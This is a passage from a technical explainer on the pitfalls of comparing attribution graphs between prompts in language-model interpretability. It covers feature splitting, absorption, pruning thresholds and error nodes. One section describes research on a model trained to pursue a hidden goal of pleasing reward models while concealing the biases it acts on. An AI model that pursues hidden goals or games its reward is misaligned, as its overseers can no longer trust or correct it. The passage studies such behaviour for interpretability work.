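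The researchers tested whether the suppression mattered using 100 randomly chosen concepts. In runs with an injection, they progressively returned the gates to the values they had without one, and the detection rate fell from 39.5 per cent to 10.1 per cent. In runs without an injection, they set the gates to their suppressed values, and the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1 per cent of the time. Suppressing the gates therefore causes much of the "Yes" response, but something else must contribute, because suppression alone didn't reproduce the full effect.

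They also tested the 200 features that pushed hardest toward "Yes". Ablating them made no meaningful difference to detection, and copying their activations into runs without an injection produced almost no detections. This is the clearest example among these cases of what a list of positive contributions can miss. The features that mattered were promoting "No" less strongly than usual, so someone who explained the "Yes" by the features that most favoured it would have overlooked them.

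Earlier features called evidence carriers inhibit the gates. The carriers' activation rises with the strength of the injection. For the highest-ranked gate, ablating all the carriers raised its activation from about 1,700–2,300 to about 3,800–5,950 across six concepts, while ablating control features with little connection to the gate barely changed it. But there are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and different concepts activate different ones. Ablating the top-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly, so no small group of them was necessary.

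A simple list of differences would probably include many of these redundant carriers but omit the most important gate. During an injection, that gate's activation was about 2,000, well below its normal level but far from zero.

The study leaves the role of attention unclear. No single attention head was critical, but the attention layers together helped carry the signal. The gates also explain only whether the model reports a thought, not how it identifies the concept. When the researchers made the model begin its reply by saying it had detected something, it named the concept correctly in 57.7 per cent of runs, and still did so in 46.2 per cent after they restored the gates.

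### A feature that every dialogue switches on

The Jordan and Batkin prompts are both dialogues, so comparing them can't show what the dialogue format contributes. The format evidently contributes something, because when Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no human or assistant turns, the model continued with "Pickleball".

In another part of their study, they deliberately varied the format. They examined a model trained to pursue the hidden goal of pleasing reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The training data included fictional documents about biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training rewarded the model for acting on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on biases it had only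 read about.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model, using the fictional documents but no dialogues. In ordinary text, one feature fired almost exclusively on mentions of the fictional research or the biases. They then presented each of 100 short questions and statements both as a human's message to an assistant and as plain text. The feature fired on all 100 dialogues and one plain text. That plain text was a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerned poems. Five related features each fired on 19 to 100 per cent of the dialogues and at most 3 per cent of the plain texts.

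The content is the same within each pair and varies widely between pairs, so only the format plausibly explains the pattern. A natural alternative would be to compare one strange reply with an ordinary reply from another dialogue, but that would have missed the feature.

To see whether the features affected behaviour, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited them as a group. The model tended to follow a requested poem with an extra verse about the poem itself, one of the biases described in its training data that it was never trained to act on. Inhibiting the features reduced its probability from about 48 per cent to about 12 per cent. In a reply about law schools, the unmodified model went on to recommend calling the emergency services in 42 per cent of 50 samples and voting in 56 per cent. With the features inhibited, those figures fell to 6 per cent and zero.

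In a third example, the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. The bias features appeared in the graph for that answer, but they contributed weakly. Ordinary recipe features, such as ones for herbs, contributed more, apparently because training had tied chocolate directly to any mention of cooking. Pushing the bias features to negative values still changed the answer to "vegetables", so they could influence the answer without being the main reason for it. A 100-to-1 contrast in how often a feature fires therefore doesn't show whether it is the main reason for a particular reply or a lesser influence.

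Lindsey and colleagues used a comparison to investigate why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused one harmful request later than it should have. The comparison suggested that a feature was missing, and activating that feature could make the model refuse immediately.

### How often comparisons mislead

All of these comparisons were informative, which is why they were published. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs and a biased sample, and say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure is for attribution graphs in general, not comparisons between them. It also counts cases in which the researchers felt they had learned something, so it doesn't measure how many satisfying explanations were wrong.

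The researchers took some precautions against wrong explanations. Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped their features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results, and they reported the interventions that failed. Ferrando and colleagues set aside 40 per cent of their entities for testing and used randomly chosen features as a baseline for steering. These precautions make the individual findings more credible, but they don't give an error rate for the method.

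The cases are also easier than the ones for which researchers most need the method. Lindsey and colleagues could draw on an earlier result about known entities, and they knew what hidden goal the altered model was supposed to have. In the introspection study, the possible answers were "Yes" and "No", so it was clear what a suppressed default would look like. These successes are weak evidence of how likely the method is to work when nobody knows what the model might otherwise have done.

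Estimating those chances would require a record of every comparison researchers attempted, including those that pointed to the wrong feature or to none, but researchers rarely publish the failures. This handful of successes could come from a method that finds the right feature nine times in ten, or from one that finds it once in ten but was tried many more times.

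## Whether the same features can be matched across prompts

Researchers who compare attribution graphs treat an inactive feature as a missing concept, and whether this is justified depends on the dictionary. Within one dictionary, each feature's number refers to the same learned direction on every prompt, so anyone can check whether feature 74,108 fired on both prompts. But researchers usually want to know whether the model used the same concept on both, and different features can represent the same concept.

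The same feature can also fire on two prompts for unrelated reasons. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues kept a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. If they had compared that prompt with one about corporate synergy, the feature would probably have looked like something the two prompts had in common.

### One concept, several features

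In feature splitting, a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. To see how this affects a comparison, suppose the dictionary for the earlier toy circuit has no general "known name" feature, only K1 for known athletes and K2 for known writers. Each has a weight of −2 on C, the "can't answer" feature, and the rest of the circuit is unchanged.

| Name in the prompt | K1 | K2 | C's score | C |
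|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 3 | 0 | −2 | silent |
| Jane Austen | 0 | 3 | −2 | silent |
| Michael Batkin | 0 | 0 | 4 | active |

The model recognises both Jordan and Jane Austen, and C is inactive for both names, but K1 is active only for Jordan. A researcher who had labelled K1 "known name" after reading a few texts about athletes would wrongly conclude from the comparison that the model doesn't recognise Austen.

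Splitting also undermines the advice to vary the prompt pairs. Adding a pair with a famous novelist helps eliminate a bystander that responds to athletes. Here it would also eliminate K1, which did suppress C for Jordan, and no suppressor would remain after both comparisons.

The edges into C show the mistake. K1 contributes 3 × −2 = −6 for Jordan, and K2 contributes −6 for Austen. If a feature disappears and the scores of its targets don't change, another feature has probably replaced it.

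Ameisen and colleagues tested for splitting in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their graphs often contained features that seemed to make the model output a particular word, so they wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. Every feature they found fired on only some of the prompts, perhaps because each represents a different kind of context that calls for the word. Comparing two of these prompts could easily turn up a "say 'during'" feature on one and not the other, even though the model outputs "during" on both.

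The features also appeared to become less general as the dictionary grew. The dictionaries for this model ranged from 300,000 to 30 million features, so whether a feature shows up as missing in a comparison depends partly on the dictionary's size. A smaller dictionary would probably split fewer concepts, but it would also capture less of the model's computation.

Even two dictionaries of the same size may split a concept into different features. Training starts from random values, so features in different dictionaries don't correspond just because they have the same number. Researchers who have two dictionaries for the same model can repeat the comparison with the second and check whether the difference remains, but they would have to match features by what they do, which is harder than matching numbers.

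Arithmetic gives a clear, real example of the split. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and others that respond to endings of 7 and 8. Both kinds feed features for answers ending in 5. Comparing the graphs for 36 + 59 and 37 + 58 should therefore show different features at the earlier step and shared ones at the later step. Ameisen and colleagues first mistook one of the 6-and-9 features for a general "sum ends in 5" feature, because they had labelled it from examples of text. With that label, its inactivity on 37 + 58 would have looked as if the model had failed to work out the last digit. They caught the mistake because they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 addition problems, which isn't possible for a concept like refusal.

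### A general feature with a hole in it

In feature absorption, a general feature exists but does not fire on cases that a more specific feature represents instead. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

The penalty that keeps features sparse encourages this. Suppose the model represents New York as 2u + 2n, where u is a direction shared by all US cities and n is a direction specific to New York. Let both have length 1 and be perpendicular. A dictionary can reconstruct this vector exactly in two ways:

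- A "US cities" feature writes u and a "New York" feature writes n, each with an activation of 2.
- The "New York" feature writes u + n with an activation of 2, and the "US cities" feature stays silent.

For each active feature, the penalty Ameisen and colleagues use is proportional to

tanh(c × length of the feature's output vector × activation)

where c is a constant. With c = 1, the first option costs 2 × tanh(2) = 1.93. In the second, the output vector has length √2, so the cost is tanh(2.83) = 0.99. The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty is about half as large, so training favours the version with the hole.

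To stay silent on New York, the "US cities" feature can learn to subtract the New York direction from its score:

score of "US cities" = amount of u − amount of n

For Dallas this gives 2 − 0 = 2, and for New York it gives 2 − 2 = 0. A comparison of the two prompts would then list "US cities" as active only for Dallas, which would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't represent New York as being in the United States. But a later feature that reads the u direction receives 2 from "US cities" on the Dallas prompt and 2 from "New York" on the New York prompt, so the same information is available to the rest of the model in both cases.

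Adding the silent feature to the New York graph as a target might make the comparison more misleading. The n direction contributes −2 to the feature's score, so features that write n would appear to suppress "US cities". In Claude 3.5 Haiku, negative edges like these correctly showed that "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features. That suppression removes the push toward an apology, whereas "New York" supplies the push that "US cities" would have given. Before treating a silent feature as important, a researcher should therefore check whether whatever it normally promotes has lost its input.

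### Prompts of different lengths

Matching positions by role works when each word in one prompt has an obvious counterpart in the other, which is often not the case with paraphrases. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) instead record the token on which each feature is most active and compare those peaks. If the peak is on a function word such as "is" or "the", they search up to seven tokens away for the content word it goes with.

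Birardi and Paulo concluded from two prompts that a feature in Gemma 2 2B promotes saying "capital". In the graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the feature peaked on the final "is" with an activation of 3.6, so from that prompt alone it could have been a feature for the word "is". On a longer sentence that ended "is the capital city", its activation reached about 63 on "the", just before "capital". A comparison at fixed positions would have missed the connection between these peaks. Comparing peaks avoids this problem, but if a feature is active in two places, only the stronger activation counts.

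Another option is to combine a feature's activations over the whole text, by adding them up or taking the largest. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, a language model tried to pick out a passage from ten candidates using only descriptions of the passage's top features. It succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time when the researchers ranked features by their largest activation and 87.0 per cent when they ranked them by the sum. Summing gives a higher rank to features that fire weakly on many tokens. It can also make a feature seem more active in one prompt than another only because the first prompt is longer.

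### How much graphs overlap

Birardi and Paulo measured how many features graphs share in Gemma 2 2B, using a public dictionary of about 2.5 million features. Their prompts came from four domains, each of which required two steps of recall. The model had to name the capital of the state containing a city, the author of the book in which a character appears, the founder of the company that makes a product, or the first name of a painting's artist. They wrote five phrasings for each of 97 entities (cities, characters, products and paintings) and calculated the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

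| Domain | All layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 0.465 | 0.543 | 0.440 | 0.293 |
| Books | 0.308 | 0.347 | 0.340 | 0.184 |
| Products | 0.364 | 0.496 | 0.308 | 0.164 |
| Paintings | 0.286 | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.212 |

If two sets are the same size, an overlap of J means they share 2J ÷ (1 + J) of their features. These figures therefore mean that about 63 per cent of features are shared for US states and 44 per cent for paintings. All four were well above chance.

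Birardi and Paulo present this as a test of stability across phrasings, but the figures seem to compare questions about different entities, such as Dallas and Oakland. The 1,592 pairs they report are exactly the number of ways to pair different entities within the four domains. If so, a good dictionary should produce some of the difference, because the two questions have different answers. The decline in late layers fits this reading, because that is where the model settles on a particular answer. The table gives a rough idea of how many differences to expect between two questions of the same form, but not how many of those differences are false absences.

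The features that did recur peaked on the same token across prompts 85 to 98 per cent of the time, but their roles were less stable. Birardi and Paulo sorted the features in each graph into named groups. A feature present in two graphs was in the same group in 76.6 per cent of cases for US states, but only 47.5 per cent for books. They think trouble matching literary names explains much of the low figure for books.

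Some changes of group were reasonable. Between the Dallas and Oakland graphs, 15 features moved from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento". Matching by name would count these as 15 differences, while matching by number would show that the same features were active in both graphs. A feature that fires before both answers probably isn't what makes the model choose Austin, so matching by number works better here.

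A second set of measurements uses linear probes, simple classifiers that read a concept such as toxicity from a model's internal vectors. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built graphs for the same model with a probe's score as the target, using 100 prompts for each of four concepts. The features that best predicted the score appeared in 6 to 21 times as many graphs as a random feature did, a pattern the researchers call a shared core.

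The ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because a random feature appears in very few graphs. The two features that best predicted the toxicity score were each present on about half of the prompts, and three useful features for truthfulness were each present on between 14 and 21 of the 100 prompts. If a feature appears on half of the prompts, independently from one prompt to the next, it will be active on exactly one prompt of a random pair half the time. We should therefore expect such differences even when both prompts involve the concept.

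A feature can also appear in most of the graphs without representing the concept. The most informative sentiment feature was present on 87 of the 100 prompts, but it fired about equally on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect film reviews. Another feature appeared in 71 graphs for questions that required several steps of reasoning and in none for questions that required recalling a single fact. That is an excellent result for a graph comparison, but the feature turned out to respond to the phrasing of the questions, such as "formal or casual".

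Palit and colleagues also compared the truthfulness graphs with the reasoning graphs, and the average overlap stayed below 0.07 at every combination of layers. The concepts, wording and targets all differed, so this is roughly the overlap to expect between graphs with little in common. It isn't directly comparable with Birardi and Paulo's figures because the two teams used different pruning thresholds.

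### Grouping features by hand

Researchers usually deal with splitting by combining related features into a supernode and comparing the groups. In a graph for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues found three features for the word "digital" that responded to it in different contexts or with different capitalisation. They treated the three as one because the acronym depended only on the word starting with D, and all three had positive edges to the same later features.

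In the toy circuit, a supernode containing K1 and K2 contributes −6 to C for both Jordan and Austen, and 0 for Batkin. Grouping the two features therefore removes the false difference between the famous names while keeping the real difference between them and the invented name. Adding up the features' contributions to a shared target is safer than adding up their activations, because an activation of 3 may have a large effect for one feature and a small effect for another.

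Ameisen and colleagues group features by the contexts they fire in, the outputs they promote or the edges they have, depending on the claim they are testing. They generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to have effects of the same sign on later features. The first condition is hard to check across prompts because K1 and K2 never fire together, so no graph contains an edge between them. Automated clustering didn't produce all the groups they needed, so they grouped features by hand, which is slow and probably loses information.

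Grouping features by hand also gives the researcher a lot of control over the result. Merging a feature found only on the first prompt with one found only on the second removes a difference between the graphs, so a researcher who decides what to merge after seeing the comparison can choose whether that difference appears. Researchers should therefore set the merging rule before making the comparison, or derive it from other prompts.

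### Grouping features by their responses to other prompts

Birardi and Paulo's method does the second of these. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes new prompts about them, usually four or five, with a similar structure. For the Dallas question, one new prompt was "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The researchers then measure how every feature in the original graph responds to each new prompt.

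Fixed rules use those responses to assign each feature one of four roles: detecting one particular word, detecting a family of related words, responding diffusely to a relationship, or promoting saying a word. For example, a feature counts as a detector for one word if it has only one peak token and that token is its peak on at least 80 per cent of the new prompts. Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode. On the Dallas prompt, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, such as "Texas" and "say Austin".

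Because the rules are explicit, another researcher can check every assignment. Moving any of the main thresholds by 10 per cent changed the role of at most 1.5 per cent of features. The four roles are coarser than the data, though, since automatic clustering of the same measurements selected between 8 and 13 groups.

The method doesn't find false absences by itself, because it measures only features already in the original prompt's graph. A run on the Jordan prompt would leave out K2. A researcher would have to run the method on both prompts and match the resulting groups, but the groups' names depend on the prompt's wording. For example, features that respond to phrases about location can get a name like "(containing) related", taken from a word in the prompt. They might get a different name if the prompt said "the state where Dallas is located".

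### Testing the groups by swapping entities

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to change one entity into another. On a prompt about the state containing Fort Wayne, they multiplied the activations of the Indiana groups by −2, which reverses their effect, and added the Minnesota groups at 20 times their original strength. The model's answer changed from Indianapolis to the beginning of "St. Paul". They did not freeze attention during the test, so it could respond to the change.

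They used two controls. One replaced the labelled features with the same number of random features from the same layers. The other took the features with the most estimated influence on the output, in order, until their total influence matched that of the labelled set. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the intended answer:

| Domain | Pairs | Labelled groups, default settings | Labelled groups, best settings | Random features | Influence-matched features |
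|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 31.4 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Books | 90 | 6.7 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Products | 132 | 23.5 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The labelled groups did far better than either control in the first three domains. For paintings, the influence-matched test covered only 56 pairs. The labelled groups succeeded on 16.1 per cent of them, and the difference from the control could easily be chance.

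The "best settings" column uses a lenient standard, counting a pair as a success if any attempt succeeded. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried changing the groups for the city, the state and the capital, alone and in every combination, seven versions in all. If a version failed, they searched for a strength that worked. They also searched over strengths for the controls and tried three sets of features per pair for the random control, but they didn't try the seven combinations for either control.

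The random figure for US states also has a problem. Birardi and Paulo report that single random sets succeeded 4.6 per cent of the time at the default strength, and the best of three sets does at least as well as the average set. But even if no two of the three sets succeeded on the same pair, the best of three would succeed only 13.8 per cent of the time at that strength, far below 72.8 per cent.

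A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the labels from the effect of extra attempts. Birardi and Paulo tried to change the answer to Austin from each of the 49 other states' prompts. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the 49, a set of 22 features chosen and grouped by hand succeeded for 38, and the best influence-ranked set succeeded for 6. When they shuffled the labels on the 22 features and again allowed all seven combinations, they got no successes. So several attempts alone aren't enough, and the labels contain information about which features belong together.

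But in an earlier version of the same experiment, the influence-ranked sets succeeded for 63 to 82 per cent of the states when the automatic labels were used to choose which features to change. Without the labels, the same sets succeeded for 2 to 12 per cent. Much of the success therefore comes from picking the right subset of groups. That is useful, but it's a weaker result than showing that the groups work without this selection.

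The experiments also show that making an answer disappear proves little. At the default settings, random features removed the original US answer 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 92.8 per cent for the labelled groups. In the other three domains, random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled groups did. A researcher who ablates a supernode and sees the answer vanish should check whether ablating a random set of features of the same size also removes it.

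Some groups were still too broad. In one attempted swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model answered "Hutchinson", a Kansas city that isn't the capital. The "Kansas" group seemed to represent Kansas cities in general. A comparison using this group could correctly show that Kansas was active without explaining why the model said "Topeka".

### Dictionaries with more than one level

Ameisen and colleagues point to two other approaches. "Matryoshka" autoencoders train a small dictionary inside a larger one so that general and specific features can coexist. The small dictionary has to reconstruct the model's vectors on its own, and the full set then adds detail. In principle this discourages absorption. If "US cities" is in the small dictionary and "New York" isn't, the small dictionary's reconstruction gets worse when "US cities" doesn't fire on New York. The other approach, "meta-SAEs", leaves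 the dictionary unchanged and tries to unify related features afterwards.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs* tested a slightly different type of nested dictionary in Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model. Half of its 32,768 features had to reconstruct the average of the model's vectors over a turn of conversation, and all of them together had to reconstruct each token's vector. The error on individual tokens was only slightly higher than for an ordinary dictionary of the same size (0.167 compared with 0.162).

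However, the nested features didn't describe the text as well. A language model judged which of two lists of features described a turn more completely, and it chose the nested dictionary's better list in only 31.5 per cent of that list's comparisons. It chose the ordinary dictionary's lists in 60.2 and 67.0 per cent of theirs. None of these tests measured whether the general features keep firing when specific ones do, which is necessary for using a hierarchy to compare graphs.

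### Comparing passages instead of features

A researcher who only wants to know which part of the prompt influenced the answer doesn't have to match features and can instead add up the contributions of all the features in each passage. Splitting then matters much less, because K1 and K2 count toward the same total if they fire in the same passage.

The test with the 12-paragraph system prompt in *Turn-Averaged SAEs* worked this way. It also used dictionaries trained on the average vector of a turn, which give each feature one activation per passage, regardless of length. This removes the need to align tokens and makes the graphs smaller. For a 250-token conversation with 10 turns, a graph covering four layers would have about 5,000 candidate nodes instead of 128,000.

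The neutral request was needed as a baseline because some paragraphs contribute a lot whatever the user asks. With the turn-averaged dictionary, the paragraph about marine biology had 13.8 per cent of the system prompt's attribution on the neutral request, and the one about showing the steps in maths problems had 6.2 per cent. A question about coral reefs raised the first to 14.1 per cent, and a multiplication problem raised the second to 7.0 per cent. The maths paragraph's share therefore rose more, by 0.8 percentage points compared with 0.3, although its raw share alone would make it look unimportant even when the user asks for a calculation.

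The changes were small, between 0.3 and 1.9 percentage points. A rise of 0.3 points is hard to interpret without knowing how much the shares of the other 11 paragraphs changed on the same query. The method also loses the detail that makes attribution graphs useful. From a paragraph's total, a reader can infer that an instruction about maths may have mattered, but not which concepts the model took from it or which feature it suppressed.

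## Differences created by pruning, error nodes and frozen attention

A feature that fired on a prompt can be missing from that prompt's graph, even when the dictionary has the right features and the researcher matches them correctly. If the feature fired on both prompts but is missing from only one graph, the comparison shows a difference that the method created. The method can also hide a real difference.

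### How pruning ranks features

Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph by estimating how much each node influences the output and keeping the most influential nodes. In the toy circuit for known names, the target is C, the "can't answer" feature, which receives 4 from the dialogue features and −6 from K, the "known name" feature.

1. Replace each edge with its absolute value, which gives 4 and 6.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. The dialogue features now have a share of 0.4 and K has 0.6.
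3. Multiply the shares along each path to the target, and add up the paths. If the name supplies all of K's input and a tenth of the dialogue features' input, its influence is 1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.64.

If A is the matrix of shares, the third step computes A + A² + A³ + …, where A² covers paths of two edges and A³ covers paths of three. When there are several possible outputs, Ameisen and colleagues average the influences, weighting each output by its probability.

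They then rank nodes by their share of the total influence and keep the top ones until the shares add up to about 80 per cent. They score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence, and keep the top edges up to about 98 per cent of the total score. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. They call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to read.

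They also mention a variant of the first step that sets negative edges to zero. This would be a poor choice for finding suppressors. K's only edge is negative, so its influence would be zero and pruning would remove it, even with C as the target.

Dividing by the total can cause pruning to remove a feature from one graph but not the other, even when it contributes the same amount on both prompts. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the target on each prompt. If the target's other inputs have absolute values totalling 2 on the first prompt and 18 on the second, the feature's share falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, and pruning might remove it from the second graph.

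### Kept on one prompt, cut on the other

A feature can also have the same share of the influence on both prompts and still appear in only one graph. In this example, the feature of interest has 15 per cent of the influence on each prompt, and the threshold is 80 per cent:

| Prompt | Influence of each node (%) | Running total (%) | Feature with 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 25, 15, 10 | 50, 75, 90, 100 | cut |
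| B | 40, 20, 15, 14, 11 | 40, 60, 75, 89, 100 | kept |

On prompt A, two strong nodes account for most of the 80 per cent, and adding the feature would take the total past the threshold, so pruning removes it. On prompt B, the nodes ranked above it are weaker, so pruning keeps it. A comparison of the pruned graphs would list the feature as present only on prompt B.

The result also depends on how the software treats the node that crosses the threshold. Ameisen and colleagues' published pseudocode drops it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* takes the smallest number of top nodes that reaches 80 per cent, which would keep the feature on both prompts. But if the influences on prompt A were 55, 27, 15 and 3 per cent, the top two nodes would total 82 per cent, and this rule would cut the feature on prompt A while keeping it on prompt B.

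A small change in the threshold can change a graph a great deal. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym prompt at four thresholds. The completeness score here is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining graph accounts for:

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

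The default graph leaves out 181 nodes that are present at a threshold of 0.95. Not all studies use the default. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) selects features up to 95 per cent of cumulative influence, so a feature missing from one study's graph might well have appeared in another's.

### Features the software never reached

Building a full graph means computing the edges into every active feature, which takes a lot of time and memory on a long prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore sometimes build the graph adaptively. They first compute the edges into the outputs and use them to estimate which features matter most. They then compute the edges into those features, update the estimates and repeat until they have explored a set number of nodes. The software treats unexplored features as error nodes.

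*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits its graphs to 7,500 feature nodes, which is also an open-source tool's default according to the package page *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether model-written code is correct, sets the limit at 8,192 and skips prompts longer than 550 characters.

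A fixed node limit covers a smaller share of a long prompt than of a short one. At 235 active features per token, the average for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku dictionary, 7,500 nodes would be enough for about 32 tokens, so a 60-token prompt would lose almost half of its active features. The software leaves out the features it estimates to be least influential, but it estimates this from an unfinished graph, so it underestimates features that act mainly through unexplored ones.

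A feature can therefore be missing from a graph for three quite different reasons:

| Reason | Activation on the prompt | What would make it appear |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | zero | adding it to the graph as a target |
| Active but pruned | above zero | a higher pruning threshold |
| Never explored | above zero | a higher limit on nodes |

Only an inactive feature could be the silent one that a comparison is meant to find.

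### Making the two graphs comparable

The simplest check is to look up the feature's raw activation on both prompts. This takes one run of the model and the dictionary on each prompt and separates inactive features from the other two kinds.

The feature's score before the threshold is also worth recording, because if the feature only just failed to fire, its absence is doubtful. Li trained several dictionaries for Pythia-70M from different random starting points and tried to reconstruct one dictionary's graph from another's, expressing each feature as a combination of the other dictionary's features. The reconstruction captured 85 per cent of the graph, measured by the squared size of its edges, when it could use all of the other dictionary's features, but 47 per cent when it could use only the active ones. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features that were closest to firing recovered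 73 per cent of the loss, while a random tenth recovered 11 per cent. So what one dictionary represents with an active feature, another often represents partly with features that narrowly miss the threshold.

To compare the graphs themselves, the researcher can prune them together, keeping a feature in both if it survives pruning in either. In the example above, the feature would stay in both graphs with 15 per cent of the influence, and the false difference would disappear. Pruning together can't recover a feature that is missing from both graphs, such as one that suppresses a silent feature. To find that suppressor, the researcher has to make the silent feature the target of attribution.

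The software's default settings can give the two graphs different targets. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* targets the most likely next tokens, using as many as needed to cover 95 per cent of the probability, up to ten. If those tokens differ between the prompts, pruning can rank a feature differently in the two graphs even if the feature behaved identically on both prompts.

The researcher should also repeat the comparison at several thresholds. If a difference appears at 0.8 but vanishes at 0.9, pruning probably caused it. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image-generating diffusion models, measures how much attribution pruning removes. With its default settings, pruning widens the average gap between the attributions and the total they should add up to by about 4 percentage points. Reporting that figure for each prompt would show whether one graph had lost much more attribution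 than the other.

### Where tracing stops

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output ends when it reaches one, whatever the pruning threshold. This can create false differences between the graphs when the dictionary reconstructs activations better on one prompt than on the other.

Suppose the model recognises both Michael Jordan and Jane Austen, and suppresses C in the same way for both. On the Jordan prompt, the dictionary captures the suppression as K, which contributes −6 to C. On the Austen prompt, the dictionary doesn't capture the suppression, so an error node contributes the −6 instead. C's score is −2 on both prompts, but the comparison lists K as active only for Jordan.

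The mistake also affects earlier parts of the graph. On the Jordan prompt, the features that recognise the name influence C via K. On the Austen prompt, the matching path ends at the error node, so the features behind it get no influence from that path. Pruning may then remove them even though they are active, so one poor reconstruction can make a whole chain of reasoning appear to be missing.

The edges from error nodes to the target help catch this. Here they total 0 for Jordan and −6 for Austen, and that change exactly offsets the loss of K. When a feature's contribution disappears and the errors' contribution changes by a similar amount, the difference is more likely to come from the dictionary than from the model. But if many features and several error nodes change at once, the totals won't show which error replaced which feature.

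Unusual text makes the problem much worse. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model refusing a harmful request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the features behind the refusal came from. They suggest that the dictionary did badly because the text was so unlike its usual input. Comparing this prompt with a normally spelled version would probably produce a long list of features found only on the normal version. That list would reveal little about how the model processed the scrambled request, which it evidently recognized well enough to refuse.

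Errors matter on ordinary text too. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored graphs from four dictionary designs on 100 prompts. For three of the designs, completeness was 0.89 to 0.90, so about a tenth of the important nodes' input came from errors. The replacement score was only 0.58 to 0.62. This score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output without passing through any error node. Small losses that accumulate along a path could produce the gap between the two scores. If a tenth of the influence came from errors at every step, only 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, would remain after five steps.

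These are averages, but a comparison depends on the two specific prompts. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) calculates the total and average influence of error nodes in each graph, as part of an attempt to tell correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones. A researcher could use the same figures to see when one prompt has much more error than the other. The paper also suggests that a sparse, fragmented graph may indicate failed reasoning, but such a graph could equally mean that the dictionary reconstructed that step badly.

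### What the errors contain

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) suggests that an autoencoder's errors aren't just random noise that a researcher could reasonably ignore. It divides the error into a part that a linear function of the model's internal vector can predict and a part that it can't. The paper hypothesises that the predictable part consists mostly of features the dictionary hasn't learned and of dense information, which doesn't break down into rarely active features. The rest would be mostly error that the autoencoder itself introduces. If so, an error node may hide a concept the model was using or correspond to nothing in the model.

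Li's more recent experiments show that errors change along with the features. After Li zeroed a feature at one layer, the features that switched on or off at the next layer added up to a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the model's own, at the median. A change in the error cancelled the excess. So a comparison that lists only the features can make two internal states look further apart than they are.

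This explains why the margin graph did worse than the standard graph in the subject–verb agreement test. Li left the error at its old value, so nothing cancelled the excess. The margin graph's predictions of the output were off by 0.285 on average, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change.

The loss was larger over two layers. When Li passed on only the features' predicted change at the middle layer, the error at the third layer was 0.884 for the standard graph and 0.999 for the margin graph. An error of 1 is no better than predicting no change. Following the change through the model's full internal vector instead reduced the error to 0.053.

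Those results depend heavily on the type of dictionary. They come from TopK autoencoders, in which a feature's activation jumps when it enters or leaves the active set. Features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84 per cent of the change in activations in the public TopK pairs, but only 5 per cent in the one pair Li tested that had no such jump. The JumpReLU features in Ameisen and colleagues' dictionaries also jump, from zero to their threshold, so they may have the same problem, but Li didn't test any JumpReLU features.

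### Differences that run through attention

A feature can also affect the output by changing where the model attends, but a graph with frozen attention has no edge for that effect. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the answer, but not why the model attended to that word. They report many prompts where this omission made their graphs essentially useless.

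Such a feature may well be on the list of features active on only one prompt. But it has little or no measured influence on the target, so pruning is likely to remove it, and a researcher who sees its weak edges is likely to dismiss it.

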